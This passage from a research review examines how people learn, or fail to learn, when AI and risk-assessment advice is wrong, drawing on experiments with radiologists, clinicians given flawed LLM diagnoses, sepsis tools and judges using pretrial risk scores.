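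Participants found the wrong scores more surprising, trusted them less and moved further away from them. The statistical analysis suggests that surprise explains all of the errors' effect on trust and part of their effect on the scores people gave. This makes sense, since someone with no opinion of an applicant has no reason to find a low score odd. But the researchers measured surprise and trust at the same time, so they can't show that one caused the other. They also changed their planned analysis when they wrote the paper, to treat surprise as the link between the errors and their effects.

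People were still not very good at telling the two sets of scores apart. They rated the algorithm's accuracy at 2.7 on a five-point scale after the three correct scores and 2.5 after the three wrong ones.

Half the participants also saw a chart showing how each qualification had affected the algorithm's score. When the score was wrong, the chart contradicted the CV. For example, it might show English skills lowering the score of an applicant who spoke fluent English. The researchers had hoped the charts would help people catch the errors, but people who saw them stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not. They also said that they understood the algorithm better. Similarly, in Rismani and colleagues' writing experiment, people who learned more about how the assistant worked left more errors in their letters.

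Hunsicker and colleagues collected their data in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and all the algorithm's errors were in the same direction. Still, about 40% of participants said they had some experience selecting applicants, and the main results held when the researchers accounted for this.

More practice may not help much without feedback. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 members of the British public each saw 15 pictures of moles and other marks, along with predictions from an AI system that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They rated how far they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was, but never learned which predictions were right. The researchers found no evidence that participants' trust came to match the system's performance better as they went through the cases.

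### How the volunteers' situation differs from professional use

The table sets out what people in each experiment had to learn from.

| Experiment | People | Cases seen by each person | Feedback on the advice | Pattern in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues (CAJA) | About 19 per version | More than 45 | After every choice | Combinations of visible features |
| Anthis and colleagues | 577 | 10 demonstrations | During the demonstrations | Simplest or most complex diagrams |
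| Biswas and colleagues | 240 | 30, in three tasks | After every choice | Different error rates for each task |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | 218 | 6 | None | Scores too low for three applicants in a row |
| Ventura and colleagues | 418 | 15 | None | No single rule |

Only CAJA combines a hidden pattern of errors, steady feedback and enough rounds to watch someone work it out, but it has by far the smallest groups. The larger experiments of 2026 give better evidence about general levels of trust, but less evidence about whether people can learn which cases a system gets wrong.

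CAJA is also easier than professional work. A player who doubts Marvin can press a button and get the right answer for free, whereas a doctor who rejects a system's advice has to rely on their own judgment or order another test, and either can be wrong. CAJA players also know exactly what each mistake will cost them, but a judge has no table of payoffs for releasing or detaining a defendant.

Professionals may know enough to see at once that a recommendation makes no sense, and they may use the same system for months or years rather than the volunteers' half hour. But longer use also gives them more time to forget earlier errors, and it only produces more learning if they find out the outcomes. It is hard to say from these experiments whether a typical clinician or judge would learn faster or slower than the volunteers.

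### Telling people where a system fails

If people are slow to learn a system's errors from experience, it might be better to tell them. The simplest approach is to state the system's overall accuracy. This may correct someone whose opinion of the system is far too high or too low, but it doesn't help them decide which recommendations to reject. With CAJA's payoffs, a player who knew only that Marvin was right 90% of the time should accept every verdict, including those on small circles.

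Ventura and colleagues, summarizing earlier experiments, write that the accuracy people observe often influences their trust and reliance more than the accuracy they have been told about. In their own experiment, participants were told the melanoma system's overall accuracy but did not simply repeat that figure in their ratings.

A confidence score gives the user new information about each case. The experiment *Learning to Trust*, described earlier, found that people can learn what such scores mean with practice. But *The Belief Update Gate* cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust without reliably improving the joint performance of the person and the AI. This could be because a person who is told the AI is unsure may have no better basis for deciding.

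Scores can also conflict. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment, each prediction came with a melanoma score and a reliability score, which measured how similar the picture was to those the system had learned from. One prediction scored 98 out of 100 for melanoma but only 11 for reliability. Participants had to interpret these scores without ever finding out how often predictions with such low reliability were wrong.

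The same experiment tested whether examples during onboarding, the introduction people get before using a system, would help. One group saw no examples. Three others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction, even though the mark on the skin was the same.

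Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference to people's trust. People who were warned about altered pictures differed from those who saw no examples in how closely their trust in individual predictions matched the system's performance, but only on three of the six performance measures. After the researchers adjusted for pre-existing differences between the groups, the warning had no lasting effect on trust in the system as a whole. This may be because people learned from the warning that the system was fragile, but not what kinds of pictures to expect it to fail on.

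In an experiment by Ventura and colleagues, the pictures people saw and the introduction they got had about equal effects on how much they said they trusted the system. Each participant saw one of five sets of pictures. The set explained about 6% of the variation in trust ratings, and the introduction added about 5%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people see matter more than the introduction, because the set explained about 31% of the variation in how closely trust matched the system's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the system performed better on some sets than on others, so the gap between trust and performance would have varied from set to set even if everyone had given the same ratings.

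Describing the failures directly to users has given more encouraging results. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, and some had help from an AI system that they knew was 90% accurate. A third group had the same help and knew the same overall figure, but also saw a short description whenever a case belonged to one of two types on which the system did badly. The description, which included the system's accuracy on that type, appeared on 10 of the 30 cases.

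The descriptions could make people more accurate in two ways. People corrected more of the system's mistakes on cases with a description, and they relied on the system more for the other cases, where it was usually right. Their ratings of how trustworthy and helpful the system was did not change significantly, so a trust survey would not have detected the improvement in how they used its advice.

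Descriptions helped less on tasks where people could already see that the system was wrong, or where they couldn't work out the right answer themselves. Someone who learns that a system has probably mislabelled a fake review as genuine can choose the other label, but if it has probably named the wrong bird, they still have to know which bird it is.

These participants also had an easier job than most users would, because the description appeared on the screen when it applied. They didn't have to remember it or recognize which cases it covered. The experiment shows that people can use accurate information about a system's failures, but it doesn't show that they can learn it. A hospital could display similar warnings beside a recommendation, but someone would first have to test the system on enough patients to find the groups it fails on. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions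 short and limiting them to common or serious failures, since people start to ignore messages that appear all the time.

A description also goes out of date when the system changes. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers could repeat their tests on each new version and give users new descriptions with it. Their experiments did not include an update, so we don't know whether people would replace an old warning with a new one or mix the two up.

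## Experiments with medical and legal decisions

Unlike a CAJA player, who cannot judge an object without Marvin, a radiologist can look at a mammogram and reject a system's reading while knowing nothing about the system's record. Researchers test how well professionals do this by giving them vignettes, which are written cases or scans that resemble real work, along with advice that is sometimes wrong.

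A clinician who follows wrong advice in such an experiment has shown suggestibility, meaning that a single piece of advice changed the decision. Learning, by contrast, is a change in how someone treats advice after seeing where the system succeeds and fails. To measure learning, researchers would have to make the errors follow a pattern, tell participants the right answers, and check whether they followed wrong advice less often as the cases went on.

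Most vignette experiments measure only suggestibility. In a typical one, a clinician sees six cases, three of which contain planted errors that follow no pattern. Even a clinician who started with no idea of the system's accuracy and then learned all six answers could conclude only that its error rate was between about 18% and 82%. These experiments can show how well clinicians use their own medical knowledge to spot bad advice.

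### Planted errors in medical advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on mammograms in which Dratsch and colleagues found a very large effect. Twenty-seven radiologists each placed 50 mammograms in categories on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

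Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

The radiologists had some reason to trust the system. Someone who began with no view of its accuracy and then saw ten correct suggestions out of ten would reasonably estimate its accuracy at about 92%. But the radiologists could also see the mammogram, and most still accepted a category that the image did not support. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we don't know how well they would have read the same images alone.

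Wrong advice can have this effect even when people think it comes from a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues. People had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Participants were significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. This suggests that clinicians in such experiments respond partly to advice in general, not only to their beliefs about AI.

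*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) compared wrong advice with no advice. The study recruited 259 clinicians, nearly all in hospital medicine, to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. These patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of the three, and each condition has its own standard treatment. An AI model scored each condition from 0 to 100.

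Each clinician treated three patients alone and then six with the model. For three of those six, the researchers had marked at least one of the model's predictions as potentially harmful. About 89% of the marked predictions were wrong, and the researchers included a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect error detector.

For the conditions with marked predictions, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without the model and 50% of the time with its prediction. Each decision was whether to give a treatment, so tossing a coin would also have scored 50%. When they saw the prediction, clinicians gave more unnecessary treatments and missed more necessary ones.

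A second group of clinicians saw a message that the model was deferring to them in place of the marked predictions. Their accuracy was 55%, not significantly different from working alone. But they failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% when working alone. Some may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although each had ticked a box to confirm that it was not. Hiding a system's likely errors therefore may not lead users to decide as they would have without the system.

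The cases without the model always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the drop in accuracy. But it can't easily explain why unnecessary treatments rose from 40% to 55% among clinicians who saw the wrong predictions and stayed at about 41% among those who did not.

### Advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

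Physicians with the original recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. This understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because only three of the six cases in the flawed set had one. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each flawed case. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read a flawed recommendation was probably larger.

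The trial had no group without advice, so we can't tell whether the flawed set left physicians worse off than no advice would have. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped physicians resist bad advice even though it did not make them immune to it.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which were again wrong in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light color. The researchers produced these ratings by averaging the results of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% CI: 1.4 to 13.9).

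The trial tested the benchmark figure and the colors together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The colors seem more likely to have helped, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case and couldn't help a physician decide which recommendation to doubt. Like the descriptions that Cabrera and colleagues displayed, the colors gave physicians knowledge they would otherwise have needed to learn.

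Explanations have been less useful. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found something similar for written reasoning. After physicians saw a biased answer from a language model, their second attempt at a diagnosis was often the same as their first or worse, and seeing the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not help. The physicians tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, so they seem to have noticed a problem without being able to find the right diagnosis. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to almost 6,000.

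### Errors that nobody planted

Some experiments plant errors in half the cases, an error rate no hospital would accept in a system it bought. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the errors were the system's own. Readers diagnosed lung tissue samples with and without the system's help. The system was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%.

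In 93 of those 120 readings, the reader gave the same wrong answer as the system. In 81 of the 93, the reader had also been wrong without help, and in only 12 did the reader change from a right answer to a wrong one. Counting agreement with wrong advice can therefore exaggerate its influence, because the same cases may be difficult for both people and systems.

The result is less comforting if we consider only readers who had been right without the system. They account for at most 39 of the 120 readings (the 12 who switched, plus at most 27 others). In at least 31% of those readings, the reader gave up a correct diagnosis. Ordinary inconsistency is unlikely to explain this, because only 20 other readings in the whole trial went from right to wrong. Even in this trial, people were quite suggestible when the system was wrong, but its errors were too rare to do much damage. It helped readers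 correct 477 diagnoses, while 32 went from right to wrong.

Rejecting correct advice caused far more errors. Readers were right in 91.3% of readings with the system's help, whereas the system alone was right in 97.7%, so readers must have given a wrong diagnosis despite a correct prediction at least 340 times. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in an earlier trial. Access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored higher than they did. Experiments that measure only the harm from wrong advice miss this kind of loss.

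Some systems are wrong more often on the cases where doctors want help. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that recommends how much fluid to give a sepsis patient and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The study first compared the system's recommendations with what doctors had done for 6,928 patients. The system's treatments were better overall, according to a statistical estimate of how patients would have fared. Its advantage was significantly smaller, and may have disappeared, among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and patients for whom very different treatments all seemed reasonable.

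This is a realistic error boundary. The system's advantage depended on how complex the patient was, but it was about the same for patients with high and low scores on a standard measure of severity. Because many patients are both complex and very ill, a doctor could easily conclude that the system fails on the sickest patients.

Sivaraman and colleagues tested whether 228 American critical care physicians could cope with the system's advice on six complex cases, not whether they could learn when the system fails. Each physician treated four to six of the cases, one without advice and the rest with it, and chose among 14 to 16 treatments. A panel of five experts had rated every treatment in advance, without seeing the system's output.

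Physicians chose one of the best-rated treatments 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time when the system recommended a single treatment, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicians who received recommendations still did better than the advice itself, since always following it would have led them to a best-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time.

It is less clear that they recognized which advice was bad. The recommendation made them more likely to choose exactly the treatment it named (26.8% of the time, against 8.0% without advice), and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. The share of choices that were neighboring treatments, such as the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan, fell from 48.7% to 21.3% with good advice and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% with poor advice, though the rise was not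 statistically significant by itself. Neighbors of poor recommendations were much more likely to be among the best treatments than choices further away.

Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians selectively adapted weak advice, probably because it made them reconsider the case. A few participants described this effect, and one wrote that it felt like "someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

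However, the same pattern could arise even if physicians couldn't tell good advice from bad. It could happen if every recommendation moved them one step towards it. Many physicians are already one step away from good advice, so they would end up choosing what it recommends. Most start further from poor advice, so they would stop just short of it. Stopping there was often a good choice in these six cases, but it might not be in others.

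Other ways of presenting the advice worked less well. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider chose a best-rated treatment 47.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who saw options to avoid. The physicians who saw options to avoid made significantly worse decisions than those who got a single recommendation, although the researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to protect physicians' own reasoning.

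The table compares the main experiments. They scored answers differently, so the percentages are comparable only within a row. The accuracy figures for the lung pathology trial follow from the counts above.

| Experiment | Participants and task | Wrong advice | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Accuracy with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, mammograms | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | 80% to 82% | 20% to 46% | Not tested |
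| Jabbour and colleagues | 259 clinicians, respiratory failure | At least one marked prediction in 3 of 6 cases | Not part of the main results | 50% | 62% |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians, written cases | 3 of 6 cases | 84.9% | 73.3% over all six cases | Not tested |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Readers of lung tissue samples | 120 of 5,264 readings | About 93% | At most 23% | 83% over all readings |
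| Sivaraman and colleagues | 228 physicians, complex sepsis | About 68% of recommendations not among the best | 56.3% over good and poor advice | Included in the 56.3% | 47.1% |

### Whether experience protects against wrong advice

Expertise in the task reduces the harm from wrong AI suggestions, but even experts lose much of their accuracy. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 60 points among inexperienced radiologists, 57 points among moderately experienced ones and 37 points among the very experienced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. It adds that people defer more when advice is harder to check, which may partly explain why expertise helps, since experts can check more of the advice.

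Jabbour and colleagues found a similar difference by length of training. Seeing the marked predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, compared with 10 points among physicians.

They also asked participants whether they had used a clinical decision support tool before. Accuracy fell by 9 points among those who had and by 12 points among those who had not. The groups differed more when the model withheld its predictions. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used such tools and by 13 points among the rest. Experienced users may have understood better that the lack of a prediction meant nothing.

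The researchers did not test either comparison for statistical significance because the groups were too small. Clinicians with AI experience were also older and more likely to be physicians, so their medical training may explain the result. Clinicians who have used another AI tool also do not necessarily know when this one errs. None of these experiments compares people who have used a particular system for months with new users, although that comparison would best show whether users learn its errors.

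### Risk scores and lay decision-makers

Experiments on legal decisions mostly use members of the public. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online workers to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Each worker read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated each one's risk from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Green and Chen used only defendants whom courts had released, so that every outcome was known.

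Some participants also saw a score from a risk assessment tool that Green and Chen had built to resemble those used in American courts. The tool used five facts about each defendant, and its accuracy was similar to that of the Public Safety Assessment.

Participants earned more for better predictions. The reward for each one was

1 − (*prediction* − *outcome*)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested again and 0 otherwise. Someone who predicts a 50% risk earns 0.75 whatever happens. A prediction of 0% earns 1 if the defendant complies and nothing if not.

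People who didn't see the score earned 0.756 on average, and those who did earned 0.786. Copying the score would have earned 0.807. Of those who saw it, 64% did worse over their 25 defendants than if they had copied it, and only 24% did better.

In the data from which the defendants were drawn, 29.8% of people missed court or were arrested again. If the defendants in the experiment were typical, a participant who answered 30% every time, without reading any profiles, would have earned an average reward of about 0.791, more than either group's average. Much of the benefit of the score may have come from giving participants a better idea of how common such outcomes are.

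Green and Chen measured the tool's influence by comparing the two groups' predictions for the same defendant:

*I* = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

Here *c* is the average prediction without the score, *t* is the average prediction with it, and *r* is the score. If people predict 40% without the score, the score is 20%, and people who see it predict 28%, the influence is 0.6. The average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgment.

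When the risk score was higher than people's unaided prediction, it influenced participants more for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). Participants also set their predictions above the score more often for Black defendants (30% of predictions) than for white ones (22%). They tended to do this for people with more previous arrests and convictions, which the score already took into account. A user who doesn't know what a score includes may count the same fact twice, and in this experiment the double counting affected Black defendants more.

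### Judging the tool and oneself

At the end of the experiment, participants rated the tool's accuracy and their confidence in their own predictions. Their ratings of the tool had no significant relationship with how accurate it had been for the defendants they saw. Participants who were more confident in their predictions had done slightly worse. Participants were better at judging how much the score had influenced them.

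Green and Chen conclude that it is unrealistic to expect people to know when to rely on a risk assessment. Their evidence on confidence supports this, but their evidence on the tool's accuracy is weaker than it first appears. Everyone used the same tool, and its performance varied between participants only because they saw different defendants. Its average reward over each participant's 25 defendants ranged from 0.69 to 0.91.

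Luck could produce almost all of that range. A tool that gave every defendant a 30% risk would score 0.91 for each one who complied and 0.51 for each one who did not. Across about 300 participants with 25 random defendants each, its lowest and highest averages would be roughly 0.68 and 0.90. Participants had therefore failed to notice whether the tool had been lucky, and they could hardly have noticed, because they apparently did not learn the outcomes as they went along. Their failure is little evidence of whether they could tell a good tool from a bad one.

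*It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (Kahr and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants estimated jail time in 20 criminal cases with advice from a model of either high or low accuracy. Participants trusted the accurate model significantly more. Their stated trust in it increased over the course of the cases, and their behavior showed no decline in trust. Human-like explanations had no overall effect on trust, but they increased trust in the accurate model.

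This is better evidence of learning than a six-case vignette experiment, because the researchers followed trust over repeated decisions. But people seem to have learned only how good the model was overall. Someone could trust an accurate model more after 20 cases and still not know whether it was worse at estimating sentences for fraud or for assault.

### Lay participants are not judges

Green and Chen acknowledge that their results may not hold for judges, who have more experience predicting risk and usually know more about the tool. Judges presumably know that most released defendants come back to court, so a score might improve their predictions less than it improved online workers' predictions.

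Judges may also give a score less weight than lay people do. Green and Chen cite research in which people with more expertise were less willing to take advice, and a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges thought a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. An influence of 0.61 is therefore probably an overestimate for judges in the courtroom. They might follow fewer wrong scores than lay people but also reject more correct ones.

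The difficulty of evaluating a tool is more likely to carry over, because much of it comes from the task. A judge also has to tell luck from accuracy over a small number of cases, and never learns what defendants who stay in jail would have done if released.

The medical experiments also offer some indirect evidence. Their participants were professionals working on cases from their own field, and wrong advice still changed their decisions. But a radiologist can check a suggestion against the image, while a judge has nothing comparable for checking a prediction. This could make judges more suggestible than radiologists, or lead them to disregard scores altogether. Only think-aloud sessions with judges and records of their real decisions can help settle which.

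### How a trial's design changes responsiveness

Even an experiment with real judges may mislead if its design changes how they treat the advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) analyses this problem, using the example of a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw the Public Safety Assessment only for even-numbered cases.

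Comparing the two sets of cases shows the tool's effect only if seeing its score in one case doesn't change how the judge decides another. Raji and Liu doubt that this holds. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore a score that comes with only half the cases, but rely on it if it came with every case.

A judge's responsiveness is the chance that the judge follows a recommendation they would otherwise have departed from. In the simplest version of the model, responsiveness is *b* + *az*, where *b* is a baseline, *z* is the share of earlier cases in which the judge saw the tool, and *a* is how strongly that share affects responsiveness.

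Suppose that *b* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.4, and that the tool recommends detaining ten more defendants in every 100 than the judge would detain without it. If the judge sees the recommendation in half the cases, responsiveness is 0.4, and the tool adds four detentions per 100 cases in which the judge sees it. If the judge sees it in every case, responsiveness is 0.6, and the tool adds six per 100. A trial that showed the recommendation in every other case would therefore underestimate the effect of full adoption by a third.

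Other reactions would push the estimate in the opposite direction. A judge may have a limited capacity to act on warnings and pay less attention to each as they become more frequent. A trial that showed the tool in only half the cases would then overestimate its effect, because the judge would see fewer warnings than if the tool were used in every case. Lowering the threshold for a high-risk warning would also reduce the attention each one gets, since it would produce more warnings.

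In the third possibility in their model, which is closest to learning, the judge sees some of the tool's errors and becomes less responsive to it as the error rate rises. This requires the judge to find out the outcomes in time, which Raji and Liu note often doesn't happen before trial. The learning is also very simple, because the judge tracks only one overall error rate. A judge in this model who saw the tool fail repeatedly on young defendants would trust it less for all defendants.

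Raji and Liu then simulated these reactions using data from the Dane County trial. Different ways of assigning cases to judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for some groups of defendants, and hardly at all for others. The additional judges and their decisions were simulated, so these results show only how much a trial's design could matter if judges behave as the model assumes.

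The same reasoning applies to experiments with clinicians, where the share of wrong advice ranged widely, from 2.3% in the lung pathology trial to 50% in the language-model trials. Suppose clinicians who notice no errors follow 80% of the recommendations they would otherwise have rejected, and that this falls by 0.8 percentage points for every percentage point of errors they notice. If they noticed every error, they would follow 40% of such recommendations when half the advice was wrong, and about 78% when 2% was wrong.

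If clinicians do become more cautious when they notice errors, experiments with many planted errors underestimate how readily people follow a mistake by a system that is almost always right. The experiments would still overestimate the total harm, because a good system makes few mistakes. But clinicians who don't notice the errors would not become more cautious, and the published procedures of Sivaraman and colleagues and of Jabbour and colleagues include no step in which participants learned the right answers.

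Raji and Liu recommend assigning different conditions to different decision-makers, as well as to different cases, and varying features such as the system's accuracy. For example, a hospital could give one group of clinicians a simulated system that is wrong in 2% of cases and give another group a system that is wrong in 20%. It could tell both groups the outcomes, then compare how they respond to the same wrong recommendation.

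## What clinicians and judges say about when they rely on a tool

Most participants in the experiments had never before used the system that advised them, so to find out what people believe about a tool after months of use, researchers have to ask them.

Clinicians and judges both say they often rely on a tool when they have little other information. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 clinicians at two American hospitals about CONCERN, a system that warns staff when an inpatient may be getting worse. One physician expected to rely on such a tool more at night, when covering less familiar patients. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts about pretrial risk scores. One judge said the score was most useful when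 he had hurried into court without reading the file.

Relying on a tool more when rushed makes sense if people decide less well under time pressure, because the tool doesn't have to be as good to outperform them. But it also means they rely on the tool most when they are least able to notice its mistakes.

Some judges rely on very high and very low scores and use their own judgment for the rest. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, asked eight judges to think aloud while deciding hypothetical cases with the Public Safety Assessment, which their districts already used. One accepted scores of one or six but went back to the individual risk factors for scores of three, four or five. This habit depends on extreme scores being the most accurate, which isn't true of every tool. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, reports that outside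 auditors recommended dropping the high-risk category from Pennsylvania's sentencing tool because it was inaccurate.

### Where expectations come from

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at a community hospital who had used TREWS, a machine-learning system for detecting sepsis, for at least six months. The clinicians said they came to understand the system by watching how it behaved with different types of patient. Many also used it because a colleague or department head had endorsed it, or because they had read about how its developers tested it.

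They also compared TREWS with the alert it replaced, and all of them preferred TREWS. One physician found the old alert irritating because it kept prompting staff to order a blood test even after they had ruled out sepsis. Over two years at five hospitals, only 38% of the TREWS alerts that clinicians assessed turned out to be sepsis, but the figure for alerts like the old one was below 20% at other hospitals. A tool's reputation may therefore depend heavily on the tool it replaced.

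Two groups of users can also form different opinions of the same tool. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight nurses and seven emergency physicians at Duke University Hospital about a sepsis system called Sepsis Watch. The nurses monitor its risk scores from elsewhere in the hospital, check the records of high-risk patients and phone the emergency physician. The nurses spoke well of the system's accuracy, while the physicians trusted it less.

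The nurses had received extensive in-person training and data on the program's results, whereas the physicians had learned about it from faculty meetings and emails. Three of the eight nurses had also helped design the program, compared with one of the seven physicians. Any of these differences could explain why the nurses trusted it more.

Judges often get much less preparation. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) surveyed judges in Virginia, where a risk tool identifies drug and property offenders who might safely avoid prison. The judges were sharply divided in their attitudes and had almost no training, and some were not fully aware that the tool was available. One judge reported paying very little attention to the risk worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics."

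Of the 15 Pennsylvania judges whom Pruss interviewed, only two regularly consulted the new sentencing tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. Several asked her to show them where on the form its result appeared. One didn't believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The pandemic had disrupted the information campaign for the tool.

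Pruss argues that judges ignored the tool mainly for reasons other than distrust. The tool only suggests that a judge seek more information about a defendant, usually by ordering a report before sentencing, and the judges already had habits about when to order one. So someone can ignore a tool without having any mental model of its reliability.

People can also follow a tool without agreeing with it. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, while 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. One judge in Yacoby and colleagues' study thought officials had asked judges to defer to the Public Safety Assessment during a pilot. But one of the researchers, who had attended the training, reported that trainers told judges they kept full discretion but that nobody could evaluate the tool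 if they never followed it.

### Checking an alert at the bedside

The physicians Henry and colleagues interviewed highly valued being able to check an alert by looking at the patient, and the researchers think this may have made them more willing to use the alerts. A bedside check also gives physicians feedback within minutes, long before they learn the patient's outcome.

However, looking at the patient can confirm an alert only if the patient already shows signs of illness. An early warning may be right about a patient who still looks well, but a clinician who checks may well count it as a false alarm. After hearing from clinicians, the TREWS team made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone. This made alerts easier to check and probably easier to trust, but it reduced the warning time that makes prediction useful. The Sepsis Watch nurses sometimes made the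 same trade-off by waiting for more information to appear in a patient's record before phoning the physician.

Clinicians who check a system at the bedside are also comparing it with their own opinion, which may be wrong. Schwartz and colleagues found that clinicians judged CONCERN's accuracy mainly this way. The system shows a green, yellow or red circle for each patient, and clinicians generally trusted it more when the color matched their own impression.

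Suppose a clinician answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 of every 100 patients, a system does so for 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 74 patients (72 whom both get right and two whom both get wrong). The system is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements, and these are the cases in which it could help most. A clinician who blames the system for every disagreement will count those 18 as errors and conclude that the system is right 74% of the time, and so less reliable than they are.

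Agreement is an even weaker test of CONCERN, because its predictions come from nurses' charting. Nurses tend to chart differently when they are worried about a patient, and the developers built the system to detect this. Its predictions will therefore tend to match a nurse's worry even if the worry is unfounded.

Judges have no equivalent check, so those in Yacoby and colleagues' study compared the recommendation with the charge and the defendant's record. But the tool's score is based on much of that record, so agreement between the two doesn't independently confirm the recommendation. A judge who considers a defendant's missed court dates before looking at the score may also count those dates twice, as Green and Chen's participants seem to have done with previous arrests.

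### The failures that users name

Some complaints about a tool are too general to help anyone decide which advice to reject. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies of healthcare workers' views, most of them about sepsis care in general. The reasons staff gave for distrusting electronic warnings included frequent false alarms, low precision and a failure to detect critically ill patients.

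Other complaints describe part of an error boundary. CONCERN's users expected it to fail when charting fell behind, which could happen in an emergency, when a patient deteriorated quickly, or when staff were overworked. They also expected it to do poorly with unusual patients. One nurse gave the example of heart transplant recipients, for whom a fast heart rate is normal. One physician had seen a patient's score turn yellow because staff were charting frequently for unrelated reasons. A clinician could recognize any of these situations while deciding whether to act on a warning.

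Emergency physicians using Sepsis Watch reported false alarms for patients with flare-ups of chronic lung disease. One remembered at least two patients who went to intensive care without a call from the Sepsis Watch nurses. Another complained that ordering a blood culture reliably led to a call an hour later. That physician was already considering infection, so even a correct alert would have added little.

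The judges Esthappan interviewed thought that risk scores gave too much weight to old criminal records and unemployment. They also objected that scores left out juvenile records, victims and weapons. One judge described a 62-year-old who was charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine and had a high score because of a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a low-scoring defendant because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

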